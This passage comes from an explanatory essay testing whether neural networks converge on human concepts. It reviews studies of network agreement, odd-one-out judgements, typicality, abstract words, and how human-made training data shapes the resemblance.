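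To test this, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. When they compared the 10 nearest neighbours, agreement between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. When they compared only the nearest one, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop.

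A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Agreement also remained stable when the researchers used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours. That 1% is about 10 items in the small collection and 150,000 in the collection of 15 million. The original study had therefore found that networks agree about broad groups.

To test whether captions leave out too much, the researchers also wrote longer ones for ImageNet photographs with the help of a language model. Agreement improved, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two image networks. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. This division appears less clear in their own figures. Agreement on the average positions of the classes was 0.79, or 84% of the lowest figure for two image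 networks. Agreement on the order of items within a class was about as close, at 77% to 85% of the corresponding figure.

Finally, they tested the prediction that better language models would agree more with image networks, using 55 models, many of them newer than the original ones. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense questions. When they measured it by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models agreed with the image network no more than the strongest models in the original trend did.

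Koepke and her co-authors thank Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, for discussing their disagreements, but the original team does not seem to have published a reply. That team could point out that it had already expected differences in information to limit agreement, and had left open how much this matters. The wider field is still divided. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

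For premise 3, agreement on broad groups may matter more than agreement on exact neighbours. Two people can share a broad concept such as "car" without agreeing which of a million cars looks most like their own. The collapse at large sample sizes is strong evidence against a single shared representation of reality, but weaker evidence against shared everyday concepts. Researchers have to compare networks with people to find out whether their broad groups match.

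### The odd one out

Psychologists often study people's concepts by showing them three things and asking which is the odd one out. Given a violin, a guitar and a hammer, most people would choose the hammer. The answers show what people treat as similar without anyone having to define a concept. People do not always agree, so on a standard collection of 1,854 everyday objects, an individual's choice can be predicted at best about two thirds of the time, compared with one third by guessing.

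In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues put such questions about these objects to a language model and to a model that also accepts pictures, and collected 4.7 million answers. They scored every object on 66 dimensions, chosen so that objects the models tended to keep together had similar scores. Many of the dimensions were easy to name, such as being an animal or food, and resembled those that earlier researchers had derived from people's answers. The similarities between objects derived from the models also matched patterns of activity in several areas of the human brain. People seemed to combine appearance and meaning in their choices, while the models relied more on meaning.

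This is good evidence that such models group everyday objects much as people do. But it concerns only the models' answers, which they may compute quite differently from people, as Claude did with addition.

In 2025, Zach Studdiford and colleagues compared more than 70 language models on the same kind of task. Neither the number of weights nor training on pictures as well as text made much difference to how human-like the answers were. Models that had received further training in following instructions were among the most human-like. Larger models usually predict text better, so if better prediction led to human concepts, we would expect them to be clearly more human-like. Instead, instruction training, which relies heavily on people's examples and preferences, seems to have helped. But models trained this way may just be better at understanding what "the odd one out" means.

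In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found a similar result for image networks. A network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched people's choices of the odd one out, while its training data and task mattered much more. Stronger image networks may therefore become more like each other, as Huh's team found, without becoming more like people.

### Nuance and abstract words

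Human concepts include how typical each member of a category is, as well as which things belong to it. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues tested whether language models make similar distinctions, using classic psychology data on about 1,000 items in 34 categories. The models' internal representations formed groups that matched the human categories well above chance, but the representations matched people's judgements of typicality much less closely.

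The researchers also compared how efficiently people and models form categories. Sorting 64 animals into eight equal groups instead of two makes the animals in each group more alike, but it takes three bits of information per animal instead of one. By a measure that combines the amount of information with the variation within groups, the models' categories were more efficient than people's. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept less compact categories in return for more nuance and flexibility.

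Part of the models' advantage comes from the test itself, because the researchers obtained the models' categories with a method that minimises the differences within each group. Still, the result is a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If human categories are not the most compact summaries, a learner that looks for compact summaries will not necessarily arrive at human categories. People classify penguins as birds partly because they care about ancestry and anatomy as well as typical appearance and behaviour.

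The differences are larger for words that are abstract in the everyday sense of naming things nobody can see or touch. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that language models reached a correlation of about 0.33 with people on such words, compared with about 0.91 between people. The models were also more similar to each other than to people. Random errors would not have matched in this way, so the models seem to share a way of treating these words that differs from ours.

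The low correlation fits the suggestion that concepts like "justice" depend on human life in a way that "tree" does not. It is also surprising, because the models were trained on far more text about justice than any person has read. They continue texts about justice very well, so the low correlation counts against the view that predicting text requires the human version of every concept in it.

### Human concepts in the training data

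Human influence on the training data could explain agreement between networks and people more simply than a shared world does. In Quanta Magazine (2026), Isola explained the agreement between language models and image networks by describing both as "shadows of the same world". But language models also learn from human writing, and most image classifiers learn from labels that people chose. A network trained to separate 1,000 human categories will represent something like those categories. If it agrees with people, we cannot tell whether its task would have led to the same concepts without the labels.

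People also influence what networks learn in less obvious ways. They photograph things they have names for, place them near the centre of the picture, and write captions about features other people care about. DINOv2, the image network in most of Koepke's tests, learned without labels or captions, but its developers selected many of its training pictures because they resembled those in existing collections, including ImageNet. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim to build systems that think like people, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

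*Reality and Practice* uses this to reinterpret the Platonic hypothesis. It accepts that networks are converging, but notes that the proof for the idealised world only covers which observations occur together. In the real world, pictures and words occur together because of what people do with them. On this reading, networks are converging on human practice at a particular time, and would converge on something else if that practice changed.

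Networks also resemble each other because people build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Training made the models less similar overall, with a score of 0.864 on CKA, a similarity measure, for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. The study attributes the remaining similarity to shared designs and data. A network's width can inflate CKA, so the high score for untrained models may be partly an artefact.

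Because language models are trained on human writing, finding human concepts in them could show that those concepts help to predict human writing, but would not show that predicting the world requires them. Similarly, someone who wants to predict a chess player's moves has a reason to learn what the player means by an "attack", even if a better player would have no use for the idea.

### Comparisons with less human influence

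To test whether concepts come from the world, we need networks that learned without human descriptions. None of the available comparisons removes human influence completely, but some remove much more of it than others:

| Comparison | Human descriptions in training? | Remaining human influence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models and people on everyday objects | Yes | Training on people's preferences | Close for broad groups |
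| Language models and DINOv2 | Only for the language models | Choice of photographs | Broad groups, much less detail |
| Colours in photographs and in human vision | No | Cameras made for human eyes | Close |
| Edge detectors in networks and in mammals | Not needed | Choice of photographs | Close |
| AlphaZero and chess players | No | People invented the game | Some shared concepts, some new ones |
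| Orbit networks and physicists | No | Format and length of the input | Depends on the input |

Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in small photographs, without using any labels. The arrangement resembled how people perceive differences between colours, and so did one derived from language models. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so the photographs already leave out distinctions that people cannot see. But the pixels do not record which colours people find similar.

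Edge detectors are the clearest case of convergence without human concepts in the data, since they also appear in the brains of many mammals. *Convergence Without Understanding* notes that species resemble each other most in the early stages of vision and differ considerably in the later ones. If networks follow the same pattern, we should expect their concepts to match ours more closely for edges and colours than for categories that depend on what a creature does.

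Everyday categories are harder to test. In 2020, Emin Orhan and colleagues trained image networks without labels on many hours of video from cameras worn by young children. A simple classifier could then identify categories such as "car" and "cat" from the networks' activity. Training this way avoids both labels and the habits of photographers, although the video still reflected the children's interests and their homes. The classifier did need labels, so the result shows only that the networks' activity contained enough information to separate the categories. The networks may not have grouped things that way themselves.

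*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to networks that predict how a situation changes after an action. Such networks could in principle learn entirely from a robot's own experience, but they might then form concepts suited to the robot. People think of a chair mainly as something to sit on, so a robot that never sits would have less reason to group a beanbag with a bar stool.

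### From "do" to "must"

The comparisons support the claim that many networks form some concepts much like ours, particularly for everyday objects. The evidence that they do so for most human concepts is weaker, given the results on typicality and abstract words. The number of networks in these studies also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, the 78 image networks in the original Platonic study are not independent, because many learned from similar pictures and all came from the same research community.

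Even perfect agreement would not show that the shared concepts are necessary for good prediction. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about, so networks that agree may have learned the same accidental correlations rather than a grasp of the world. For example, two networks could agree on every input's nearest neighbours because both detect knitting rather than sweaters.

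When two networks predict well on the same task but represent it differently, neither representation is necessary for that task. This was the case for the orbit networks and for the networks that learned the clock and pizza methods. Language models and image networks have different tasks, so the differences between them show only that good prediction in general does not lead to one representation.

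If predicting well required human concepts, then as networks get better at prediction, they should also agree more with people, until the best networks agree with people almost as much as people agree with each other. In the studies by Muttenthaler and Studdiford, a network's size had little effect on its agreement with people, and the kind of training mattered more. These results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026, but so far a network's resemblance to people seems to depend more on what people put into its training than on how well it predicts.
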